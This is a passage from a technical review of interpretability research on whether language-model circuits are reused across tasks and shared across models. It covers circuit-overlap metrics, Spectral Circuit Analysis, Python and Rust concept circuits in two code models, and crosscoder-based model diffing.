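The two least similar circuits, for copying one string and for appending one string to another, still overlapped more than chance. Their index was 0.18, compared with about 0.10 for random sets of the same sizes. The extra overlap could come from copying, which both operations involve, or from machinery that the model needs for any input. Because the model only edits strings, there is no unrelated task that could distinguish these explanations.

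### Measuring consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani object that studies like these treat shared parts as evidence of a shared algorithm without checking whether every task needs those parts. They compared six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects (CopyColors), and the easy and hard sets of ARC science exam questions. They tested five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

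Each task's consensus circuit $S_P$ was built from 1,000 prompts and tested on 200 others, once with components as the parts and once with individual MLP neurons. Each model has 234 to 1,188 components and 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons. Unless stated otherwise, the results below use per-prompt circuits made up of the top 10% of parts and a consensus threshold of $P$ = 50%.

Their first measure, Reuse@P, is the average share of a per-prompt circuit $C_i$ that belongs to the consensus circuit:

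$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If a prompt's circuit has 20 parts and 15 of them are in the consensus circuit, that prompt contributes 75%.

The second measure is necessity. Disabling any large set of parts harms a model, so Li and Subramani compare the consensus circuit with a control set of the same size, drawn at random from the rest of the model. The control is also supposed to have the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. With $\text{acc}(S)$ as the accuracy after setting the parts in $S$ to zero,

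$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{control}) - \text{acc}(S_P)}{\text{acc}(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ means that nothing is ablated. If a model is 90% accurate when intact, 60% without the control set and 15% without the circuit, necessity is 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5.

The third is the specificity gap. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the number of percentage points of accuracy that the model loses on task $A$ when the circuit for task $B$ is ablated. With $T$ tasks, the gap for task $A$ is

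$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{B \ne A}\Delta_A^B$$

Suppose ablating the addition circuit lowers the model's score on addition by 60 points, and ablating each of the other five circuits lowers it by 55 points on average. The difference is 5 points, so most of the damage isn't specific to the addition circuit.

Li and Subramani calculated all three measures with both EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP multiplies the same activation differences by a modified slope, calculated as if the attention weights and some other quantities were constant.

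| Parts and method | Median Reuse@50% | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Under EAP-IG, most of a component circuit recurs across prompts, but ablating another task's circuit harms performance on a task almost as much as ablating its own. Neuron circuits are much more task-specific, but very few of their neurons recur. Mean ablation gave similar results, with EAP-IG gaps of 1.6 points for components and 36.1 for neurons.

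### What a high reuse score means

Reuse falls as the consensus threshold $P$ rises. For components under EAP-IG, mean reuse was 60.8% at $P$ = 85% and 38.5% at $P$ = 100%. Even 38.5% is high, given that a component must appear in all 1,000 per-prompt circuits to count at that threshold. For neurons, reuse was below 2% at $P$ = 75% and close to zero at 85%.

The low neuron figures are still well above chance. If each per-prompt circuit were a random tenth of the neurons, practically no neuron would appear in half of the circuits. The fixed circuit size may lower the figures. A tenth of the neurons in Gemma 2 2B is about 24,000, and many of these probably have weak scores that change from prompt to prompt. However, even in smaller circuits, neurons recurred much less than components did.

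High reuse doesn't require the model to be able to do the task. Li and Subramani also tracked component circuits through the training of OLMo-2-1B, another small language model. Reuse at $P$ = 95% was highest within the first 32 billion training tokens, at 44–67% across tasks, and fell to 26% or less for most of the rest of training. During that early peak, the model was still near chance on addition, ARC and CopyColors, so the recurring parts can hardly have been a mechanism for doing those tasks.

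Some of the reuse in Gemma 2 2B follows from the size of the circuits. Each per-prompt circuit has 24 components, the model has only 26 MLP blocks, and EAP-IG ranks these blocks so highly that they make up 93.5% of the consensus circuits. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 must share at least 22, which gives a Jaccard index of at least about 0.85 regardless of the tasks. This can't explain the whole result, because circuits in the Llama and Qwen models overlap much less and their specificity gaps are also close to zero.

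The prevalence of MLP blocks is a more serious problem for the necessity scores. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, which leaves none for a control with the same mix of parts. Other EAP-IG component circuits leave too few. The controls for these circuits therefore contain fewer MLP blocks, which probably makes the controls less damaging and inflates the average necessity of 0.56. RelP circuits in the Gemma models leave enough blocks for a proper match, and their necessity is only about 0.1. This problem doesn't affect the specificity gap, which doesn't use the control.

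### Shared and exclusive parts

The specificity gap can be close to zero even when two circuits are very different, because ablating either one may damage the model so badly that accuracy falls to its minimum in both cases. Zeroing nearly all of a model's MLP blocks could easily cause this much damage.

Ablating smaller pieces reduces the problem. For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani separately ablated the components that the two circuits shared and those found in only one, using circuits at $P$ = 100%. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components exclusive to one task's circuit generally hurt performance on the other task at least as much as on its own. For Boolean logic, IOI and CopyColors, it hurt performance on the circuit's own task little more than ablating a control set did.

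Addition was a clear exception. Ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks. Component circuits can therefore isolate task-specific parts of a model, although they rarely did so here.

IOI was an exception among the neuron circuits. Ablating its consensus neurons left accuracy unchanged, so they were neither necessary nor specific. When Li and Subramani used sparse features instead of neurons in Gemma 2 2B, ablating the 256 features shared by at least half of the IOI prompts also had no effect on accuracy. Ablating each prompt's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making that name at least 160,000 times less likely.

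They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. This is plausible, since the names differ. But the two ablations also differ greatly in size. The top 10% on one prompt is roughly 1,100 to 3,100 features, so ablating a random set of the same size would be a useful check.

Sparse features otherwise gave much the same results as neurons. Mean reuse in Gemma 2 2B was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the intact model's accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Feature circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits, which makes them easier to study, but they didn't combine the consistency of component circuits with the specificity of neuron circuits.

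### Disagreement between attribution methods

Which components a circuit contained depended more on the attribution method than on the task. The mean Jaccard index was 0.23 between EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task, and 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. A component that recurs in every EAP-IG circuit may therefore recur because EAP-IG tends to select it.

The methods also differ on specificity, but only in the two Gemma models. RelP's average gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from these models, where it was about 13 points. In the three Llama and Qwen models, it was between −1.0 and 1.1. The conclusion that component circuits aren't specific is therefore secure for the Llama and Qwen models but depends on the method for the Gemma models.

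Neuron circuits were task-specific under both methods, but their sizes varied widely. In Gemma 2 2B under EAP-IG, the circuit for the harder ARC questions had about 170 neurons and the CopyColors circuit about 6,900. A large circuit may look task-specific only because ablating it does more damage than ablating smaller ones. But size can't explain the result for ARC, since ablating its small circuit still damaged ARC performance more than ablating the other circuits did on average.

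### Spectral Circuit Analysis

In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) look for shared parts using Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), a method that compares how tasks use a part as well as whether they use it. SCA divides GPT-2 small into 168 units: the 144 attention heads and two weight matrices from each of the 12 MLP blocks.

1. Take 100 prompts and write five paraphrases of each.
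2. For each paraphrase, compute the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights. Average the gradients over the five paraphrases, which reduces the influence of wording.
3. Group the weights into blocks, with one attention block and one MLP block per layer. In each block, apply singular value decomposition to the 100 averaged gradients and keep the leading directions that account for 95% of their total squared size.
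4. Score each unit by multiplying two numbers: how consistently the block's gradients point the same way across prompts, and how much of the leading directions lies in the unit's own weights, divided by its number of weights.

SCA can find a circuit without corrupted prompts. On IOI, nine or ten of its ten highest-ranked heads, depending on the random seed, belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues identified.

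To compare tasks $s$ and $t$, SCA takes the leading directions within a unit $u$ for each task and measures how far the two sets overlap. The result is 1 if one set of directions contains the other and 0 if they are perpendicular. It then weights the overlap by the unit's importance to both tasks:

$$w(u,s,t) = \sqrt{\hat I^{\,s}(u)\,\hat I^{\,t}(u)} \times \text{overlap}(u,s,t)$$

where $\hat I^{\,s}(u)$ is the unit's score on task $s$, divided by the highest score for a unit of its type (head or MLP matrix). A unit that both tasks use in unrelated directions gets a low weight, whereas a Jaccard index would count it as shared.

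Each unit then passes through a series of tests, or gates, and receives the first label it qualifies for:

- Universal: its weights are high across all pairs of tasks.
- Family-shared: its weights are high within one family of related tasks and clearly lower in every other family.
- Task-specific: it matters much more to one task than to any other, and overlaps little with the rest.
- Mixed: it meets none of these conditions.

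The researcher chooses the task families, and the gates can't reveal a family that the researcher leaves out. Zhang and colleagues grouped 12 tasks by how similar their gradients were. The groups were number comparison, subject-verb agreement, factual recall and a cluster of gender-related tasks, with IOI and Colored Objects on their own.

### Nine universal heads in GPT-2 small

SCA labelled nine attention heads universal, all in the first three layers. To test them, Zhang and colleagues restricted the residual stream to the directions associated with these heads and measured the change in the logit difference, which they call lift. Lift was positive on all 12 tasks, ranging from 0.86 to 4.51. A random set of 22 units had negative lift on 11 of the tasks. The nine heads also did significantly better than random sets of the same size.

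Positive lift shows that the directions carry useful information, but not that the model fails without these particular heads. The random sets also came from the whole model, so they don't show whether the nine heads are special among early heads. Nine other heads from the same layers would be a better control.

The number of universal units depends heavily on the threshold. One part of the paper sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of the units' combined scores, which would label about a tenth of the units universal in any model, even one whose tasks shared very little. A separate sensitivity analysis uses a fixed threshold, which gives 30 universal units. Lowering that threshold by 20% changes the labels of 36 of the 168 units. The nine heads are best understood as some of the most widely shared units, with no clear boundary between them and the rest.

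The result also did not hold in a second model, Pythia-160M. The nine units in the universal set had little or no positive lift on most tasks. Their largest lifts were on two gender-related tasks, where a random set of 22 units did better.

The label "task-specific" has problems too. The paper's text lists seven IOI-specific heads, six of which are in the circuit of Wang and colleagues, but the table of lifts includes only six heads in the set. The text also reports no notable effect on any other task, while the table shows a significant lift of −0.53 on Colored Objects.

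That negative lift fits the earlier finding by Merullo and colleagues that the inhibition heads in GPT-2 medium slightly hurt its performance on Colored Objects. Their finding that most mover heads in GPT-2 medium served both tasks is harder to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues, who label two of GPT-2 small's name mover heads IOI-specific. GPT-2 small performs poorly on Colored Objects, so it may not have learned to use these heads for colours.

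### MLP blocks or early attention heads

Li and Subramani found that the shared core consists mostly of MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. SCA's universal set contains only attention heads.

One reason MLP blocks keep appearing across tasks is the choice of units. Li and Subramani treat each MLP block as one component, so its score combines the effects of thousands of neurons, while an attention head is only one of several in its layer. Even if each task uses different neurons, every prompt will probably depend on some neurons in the block, so the block will keep appearing.

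SCA splits each block into two matrices and divides their scores by their number of weights. In GPT-2 small, a layer's two MLP matrices have four times as many weights as the parts of all 12 heads that SCA counts. If the leading directions were spread evenly within each block, an MLP matrix would score a quarter as much as a head. Dividing by the number of weights lowers MLP matrices in the ranking for a single task, but it can't fully explain their absence from the universal set, because the comparison between tasks rescales heads and MLP matrices separately.

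EAP-IG scores changes in activations, while SCA measures how the loss depends on the weights. Zhang and colleagues note that gradients for different IOI prompts share a common direction, which they attribute partly to large gradients in early layers. If this also holds across tasks, early units could look more universal than they are.

Finally, GPT-2 small is about 20 to 30 times smaller than the models that Li and Subramani studied, and the tasks are different. Running both methods on one model with the same tasks and units would show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods. There is good reason to doubt that SCA's universal set is complete, because it omits GPT-2 small's first MLP block, which earlier work found indispensable for many tasks.

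### A failure of the method or real reuse

Li and Subramani discuss two interpretations of the shared core. Components may be too coarse a unit, so that circuits overlap even when the tasks use different mechanisms inside the same blocks. Or the model may have learned operations that it reuses for many tasks, in which case a correct method should find overlap.

For MLP blocks, the evidence favours the first interpretation. Neuron circuits for different tasks had a Jaccard index of at most 0.19, except for the two halves of ARC, so most of the recurring neurons inside the shared blocks differ from task to task. This evidence has an important gap, because EAP-IG can miss neurons that do the same routine job on the clean and corrupted prompts.

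For attention heads, there are better signs of real reuse. The experiment on Colored Objects showed that one group of heads can direct another in the same way on two tasks. In a second example, two units that SCA assigned to subject-verb agreement had lifts of 0.53 to 0.80 on the three agreement tasks, but 2.20 and 0.95 on two tasks that require a gendered pronoun. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model reuses its agreement mechanism to connect pronouns with the nouns they refer to.

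Of the three heads in Llama's shared core, one sends 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern that often means a head is idle. Another attends mostly to the body of the prompt, especially the digits in addition, the truth values in Boolean logic and the names in IOI. It may retrieve the information each task needs, but attention patterns alone don't show how the model uses that information.

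Ablating the shared parts while the model reads ordinary text would help separate general maintenance from reusable operations. Ablating a head that performs a reusable operation such as copying should harm predictions that depend on copying and leave most others unchanged, whereas ablating a head that does general maintenance should harm almost all predictions. The neurons in an MLP block may do many different things, so ablating the whole block would not distinguish the two cases. The ablation would have to target groups of neurons or directions within the block.

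A more direct test would move a signal from one task to another. In IOI, the inhibition heads' signal partly marks the position of the name to ignore. A researcher could save this signal from a prompt where the second name is wrong and insert it into a Colored Objects prompt. If the mover heads then ignored the second colour, the tasks would share a signal as well as a set of heads. Merullo and colleagues set the inhibition heads' attention by hand, so they tested only the later part of this process.

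## Whether the same concept circuits appear in other models

Nearly all the comparisons so far have been between circuits within the same model. It is harder to tell whether separately trained models develop the same circuits, because their parts have no built-in correspondence. Researchers must either match parts by what they do or compare the models on something that needs no matching.

### The universality hypothesis

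In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that similar features and circuits form in different models, an idea now known as the universality hypothesis. Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, came from image models. For example, they found neurons that detect curves in four architectures. If the hypothesis holds, researchers could build a catalogue of circuits, like a periodic table, that applies to each new model. Otherwise, they would have to study every important model separately.

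The evidence from small networks is mixed. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine the elements of mathematical groups, as in addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. They report that every network turned its inputs into matrices, multiplied them and read the answer off the product. However, several sets of matrices work, and the sets a network used varied with its random starting weights.

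In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) note that other studies found different mechanisms on the same kinds of task. They argue that for modular (clock-face) addition, these mechanisms are all versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer to a subset of the numbers and the network outputs the number that fits best. Whether two networks have learned the same thing therefore depends partly on how abstractly we describe what they learned.

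*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. For each neuron, the researchers searched the other models for one that was active on the same text. Only 1–5% of neurons had a close match. These neurons were usually inactive and occasionally very active.

Sparse features match across models much better than single neurons do. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) compared Pythia-160M with Mamba, a model of similar size that has no attention heads. Pythia features had an average correlation of 0.74 with their best matches in Mamba, compared with 0.76 for their best matches in a Pythia model trained from another seed. Single neurons showed almost no similarity. Matching features tended to be at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 usually had its match near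 layer 8 of Mamba's 24. But the closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to one token, which is weak evidence of shared computation.

### Two languages and two models

In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam moves the intersection method from the sparse model of *CSP-Atlas* to two ordinary dense models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, and adds a second programming language, Rust. The study covers 58 Python and 57 Rust concepts, all with a keyword that can also appear in a checker prompt. The mean concept fractions, in per cent, were:

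| | Python, Qwen | Python, DeepSeek | Rust, Qwen | Rust, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular constructs | 31.4 | 14.4 | 29.4 | 26.4 |
| Other constructs | 9.0 | 15.1 | 22.2 | 21.3 |
| Builtins (in Rust, objects) | 2.4 | 6.0 | 20.0 | 18.5 |
| All concepts | 7.4 | 9.7 | 21.5 | 20.1 |

The concept fractions rank similarly in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. Wilam concludes that the task determines which concepts get dedicated circuitry.

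The Python figure could arise simply because builtins have lower fractions than constructs in both models. Builtins make up 34 of the 58 concepts, and their fractions are low partly because of how the method works. If every construct had a higher fraction than every builtin in both models, and the rankings within each group were unrelated, the expected correlation would be 0.73. The real separation is probably less clean, but correlations within each group would show how much agreement remains. The Rust correlation is better evidence, because the Rust groups have similar averages. The models also differ on Python's modular constructs, which stand out in Qwen but have slightly lower fractions than other constructs in DeepSeek.

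The models differ more clearly in where the concept fractions peak. In Qwen, which has 28 layers, they peak around layer 19 for Python and layer 17 for Rust. In DeepSeek, which has 32, they peak at layers 6–7 for both languages. The deeper model peaks earlier, so the difference in depth can't explain the gap. This result also contrasts with that of Wang, Ge and colleagues, who found matching relative depths.

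Wilam then compares how the number of neurons in a circuit grows from layer to layer. For the six modular Python constructs, Qwen's circuits spike sharply at layers 2–3, while DeepSeek's are almost empty until layers 10–12 and then grow smoothly. Wilam concludes that the model determines how circuits grow. But Wilam's classification of growth patterns gives the two models the same pattern for 88.6% of Python concepts and 85.1% of Rust concepts, so the difference may affect only a minority of concepts.

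DeepSeek's concept fractions are highest at layers 6–7, but this early peak is also doubtful because the circuits for these six constructs contain hardly any neurons there. A few neurons may account for the high percentages, as with the 62.5% in *CSP-Atlas*.

### Sharing between Python and Rust

In both models, concept fractions are two to three times as high in Rust as in Python. The increase is largest for constructs with low fractions in Python, such as `return` (7.2 times) and `for` (5.1 times). Wilam's explanation is that Rust's stricter syntax makes these keywords less ambiguous. But the Rust and Python prompts are also different texts, so their wording could contribute.

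To see whether the languages share neurons, Wilam paired seven constructs that play equivalent roles, such as Python's `def` and Rust's `fn`. The score is the number of concept-only neurons the two constructs share, divided by the size of the smaller set and averaged over layers:

| Role | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration | 52.5% | 34.0% |
| Branching | 51.7% | 27.1% |
| Return | 50.3% | 17.7% |
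| Type definition | 43.4% | 14.6% |
| Loop control | 33.0% | 28.9% |
| Module import | 25.0% | 12.9% |
| Function definition | 14.9% | 3.8% |

Wilam counts any score above 10% as sharing, so function definitions in Qwen are the only case that doesn't qualify. Average sharing is nearly twice as high in DeepSeek as in Qwen, but the pairs rank in a similar order in both models.

These scores need to be compared with a baseline from non-equivalent constructs. If Python's `for` also shares half of its neurons with Rust's `return`, the score for iteration is not evidence about loops. The score also depends on the size of the sets. If the larger set contains 40% of a layer's neurons, it will include about 40% of any smaller set chosen at random, so DeepSeek's higher scores could come from larger sets. Even neurons that are really shared may not carry the same signal, a distinction that mattered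 when Franco and colleagues compared IOI in four human languages.

### Thresholds in dense models

Thresholding suits the sparse model because many of its outputs are exactly zero. In a dense model, almost every output is nonzero, so the threshold $\varepsilon$ divides a continuous range of values. Wilam tried three thresholds. At 0.001 nearly every neuron passed, and at 0.1 the concept fractions were close to zero, so all the main results use 0.5. In *CSP-Atlas*, constructs had higher concept fractions than builtins at every setting, but the new study has no comparable check. Wilam's released data, *Atlas2x2*, include masks at all three thresholds, but the most important test is whether the results hold near 0.5, such as at 0.4 and 0.6.

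A fixed threshold also makes layers hard to compare, because some layers produce larger outputs than others. In Qwen's late layers, nearly every neuron passes. If the checker masks also include nearly every neuron, the concept fraction must be close to zero. In layers with very small outputs, almost nothing passes. The fraction can be large only in layers between these extremes, where many outputs are near the 0.5 threshold and a modest difference between the main prompts and the checker prompts moves some of them across it. The peak layer may therefore show where a model's outputs reach a certain size rather than where it processes Python. One could test this by letting the same share of outputs pass in every layer.

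The consistency filter keeps only neurons that are active on at least 80% of a prompt's 50 variations. It had no effect. According to Wilam, every neuron that passed the threshold did so on all the variations, which makes these neurons "stable concept detectors".

This is a strange result for a dense model. An output that averages 0.5 and varies slightly should pass the threshold on some variations and fail on others, and a layer with thousands of outputs should have many like this. The code may have combined the variations before applying the threshold, in which case the filter would have no effect.

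Even if the result is correct, it doesn't distinguish concept detectors from neurons that are active on most inputs, since both would pass on every variation. In Qwen's late layers, nearly every neuron passes regardless of the concept, so the masks there must consist largely of neurons that are active on most of the prompts.

Other dense models have outputs like this. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) studied eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and found that the last layer of each had between 4 and 38 dimensions with extreme values on at least half of 50,000 passages of text. Setting the 38 in a Qwen model to zero lowered its accuracy at predicting the next token from 49.9% to 32.2%. In most of the models, these dimensions promote frequent words such as "the", so they have a large effect without representing a particular concept. There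 are too few of them to fill Wilam's masks, but Wilam's threshold is probably much easier to pass than the one Macocco, Graichen and colleagues used.

A concept detector should behave more like the recurring neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found, which are inactive on most text. Measuring how often each neuron in a mask passes the threshold on ordinary code would distinguish the two possibilities. Subtracting the checker mask weakens this objection for the concept-only neurons, as it did in the sparse model. However, a neuron that falls just below 0.5 on the checker prompts would still count as concept-only.

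Some concept-only neurons serve several concepts. At layer 14 in Qwen, the concept-only sets for nine Rust concepts related to types and traits, including `Option`, `Copy` and `Debug`, had a mean Jaccard index of 0.535, compared with 0.112 for random groups. Wilam sees this as a semantic category that the syntax doesn't reveal. However, a clustering of the same data suggested the group, so the comparison with random groups overstates its significance. Wilam did not detect the cluster in DeepSeek.

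Single outputs may also be the wrong unit in a dense model. Wilam's neurons are coordinates of the residual stream. In principle, one could rotate these coordinates and adjust the weights to match, which would leave the model's answers unchanged but make the masks completely different. Rotating the coordinates of the weight-sparse model would destroy its sparsity, so there is more reason to treat each one as meaningful.

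### Ablations and probes

Wilam tested whether the concept-only neurons affect Qwen's predictions on Python. The experiment sets them to zero in one layer at a time and measures the change in the log-probability of the target token on the main prompts, relative to the change on matched checker prompts. A negative score means that the ablation did more harm when the concept was present. For comparison, Wilam ablated the same number of random neurons. The scores at the layer with the largest effect were:

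| Construct | Neurons | Layer | Concept-only | Random | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Import` | 72 | 21 | −0.054 | −0.007 | pass |
| `Try` | 473 | 20 | −0.053 | +0.066 | pass |
| `While` | 299 | 19 | −0.051 | +0.042 | pass |
| `Assert` | 176 | 18 | −0.032 | +0.004 | pass |
| `FunctionDef` | 86 | 20 | −0.018 | −0.009 | marginal |
| `For` | 44 | 21 | −0.015 | −0.001 | marginal |
| `Break` | 362 | 19 | −0.032 | −0.066 | fail |

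`Break` fails because the random neurons had twice the effect of the concept-only ones. Wilam suggests that the model predicts `break` from its general context, so removing any large set of neurons hurts the prediction. Constructs with fewer than about 20 concept-only neurons showed no measurable effect.

The four passes are weak evidence. The largest effect, −0.054, would lower a probability of 50% to about 47% if the checker prompts were unaffected. The scores for random neurons range from −0.066 to +0.066, so a random set can have an effect as large as any in the table. Reporting each construct at its most favourable layer also biases the comparison towards the concept-only neurons. These neurons have outputs above 0.5 by definition, while many random neurons may already be close to zero, so setting the random neurons to zero may change less. Random neurons with similar outputs would be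 a fairer control.

The comparison between models has no causal evidence yet, because Wilam ran the ablations only on Qwen with Python. DeepSeek's circuits have no clear peak layer to ablate, so Wilam thinks they would require ablating several layers together.

Wilam also trained linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, to distinguish the main prompts from the checker prompts for each of the 24 Python constructs with keywords. Accuracy was between 97.6% and 99.7% at every layer of Qwen, even for constructs whose ablation had no measurable effect.

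Wilam attributes the gap to information in outputs below the threshold. Each of Qwen's MLP blocks writes 3,584 numbers to the residual stream. If each number differed by 0.05 between the two kinds of prompt, the two vectors would be about 3 apart. A probe could easily detect that difference if the outputs were otherwise steady, but few of the numbers would cross the 0.5 threshold, so a thresholded mask misses a concept spread thinly over many outputs. The masks do capture part of what the probes find, since pairs of constructs with similar masks tended to have similar probes (a correlation of up to 0.645, at layer 20).

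The probes may have had an easy task, though. They were already over 97% accurate at the first layer, before the model could have done much parsing, and the checker prompts differ from the main prompts in more than the concept. Training probes to tell a for loop from a while loop would be a harder test. Probes also can't show that the model uses the information they detect, but ablating the directions they find would show whether the model needs them.

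### The same prompts in both models

The two models' results may agree because both models received the same prompts, not because they process the concepts similarly. A concept fraction compares two sets of texts, so if the checker prompts for `import` resemble its main prompts less than those for `print` do, `import` will probably get a higher fraction in any model. Wilam's own explanation, that fractions are low for constructs with ambiguous keywords, also supports this. The keyword `for` would be ambiguous to two models trained on similar code, even if they processed loops differently.

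Running the prompts through an untrained model with random weights would be a useful control. If its ranking also correlated with Qwen's at about 0.65, the agreement could be explained without reference to what the models had learned. Comparing Qwen's rankings on two halves of the prompts would show the most agreement one could expect between models. If those two rankings correlated at only 0.7, then 0.65 between models would be close to the maximum.

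A third model would get the same prompts, so it couldn't rule out this explanation, but it would test whether models have coherent processing styles. Qwen has a late peak, an early spike and little sharing between languages, while DeepSeek has an early peak, smooth growth and more sharing. Wilam sees two styles here, but any differences between two models will divide into two profiles. Wilam therefore predicts that a third model with an early peak will also have smooth growth and more sharing.

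The third model should come from another family, since related models may work alike. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Universality*, Bhardia and colleagues (2026) compared how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters perform numerical comparisons. The Qwen models all relied on a few localised attention heads. In other families, the relevant information emerged much earlier and was spread over more components. This resembles Wilam's contrast between Qwen and DeepSeek, although the task and method differed.

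Other studies of language models also find partial agreement at best. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for modular arithmetic in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models have a structural similarity of 52–82%, and cautions against calling them universal. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that circuits for the same tasks differ between models with about a billion parameters. If the same is true of the largest models, each will need its own analysis. Zhang and colleagues found similar families of tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, but the units that SCA labelled universal were in early layers in GPT-2 small and in middle and late layers in Pythia-160M.

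### Learning a shared basis

Wilam's comparison doesn't require matching neurons between the two models, because it compares only the order of the concepts. For the same reason, it can't show that the models compute anything in the same way. Two models could rank all 58 Python concepts identically even if the mechanism for detecting each concept differed between them.

The alternative is to learn one set of features for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that can do this. When it compares models A and B, each feature $i$ has a single activation $f_i(x)$ on an input $x$, but a separate vector for each model:

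$$\hat z^{A}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{A}, \qquad \hat z^{B}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{B}$$

where $\hat z^{A}$ and $\hat z^{B}$ are the reconstructed activations (leaving out constant terms). A feature with a large vector in both models is shared, and one with $d_i^{B} = 0$ belongs only to model A.

In practice, these vectors are almost never exactly zero, because training rewards features that help reconstruct both models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) therefore reserves some features for each language model and fixes the other model's vectors for those features at zero. But *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports that many such reserved features still correspond to concepts that both models have, so a feature that looks exclusive to one model is weak evidence that the models differ.

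Crosscoders match features, but two models could share features and connect them differently. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues, ICML 2026) looks for shared circuits directly. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), by some of the same researchers, had learned a single set of concepts for several vision models. The new method extends cross-layer transcoders so that one set of features covers many layers of two vision models. Its training encourages sparse features and requires the reconstruction to preserve each model's output.

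For each class of image, such as rabbits, they pruned the circuit in each model and kept the features that appeared in both circuits. These overlaps typically had a few hundred features and reached 89–98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other features existed in both models but remained in only one model's circuit, so their importance differed between the models. Comparing features alone would miss this difference.

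They also used the shared features to transfer a class from one model to the other without training the second model further. This is stronger evidence than the overlap because it shows the correspondence is good enough to change what the second model does, though the transcoder had to learn from both models beforehand.

Using a shared basis also biases the comparison towards agreement. The training objective favours features that serve both models, so training may merge two features that are only roughly alike. A cross-layer transcoder can also replace a multi-step computation with direct connections from early features to the output. If it did this for both models, circuits with different intermediate steps could look the same.

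Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to define when two models work alike. They give formal conditions for two models to have equivalent interpretations, based on how similar their internal representations are, and an algorithm that estimates this equivalence for transformers.

A cross-model transcoder for Qwen and DeepSeek would test Wilam's conclusions more directly. If the models represent the same constructs at different depths, the shared features that represent a for loop should write mainly to late layers in Qwen and early layers in DeepSeek. Ablating those features should then harm each model's predictions about loops more than its predictions about other code.
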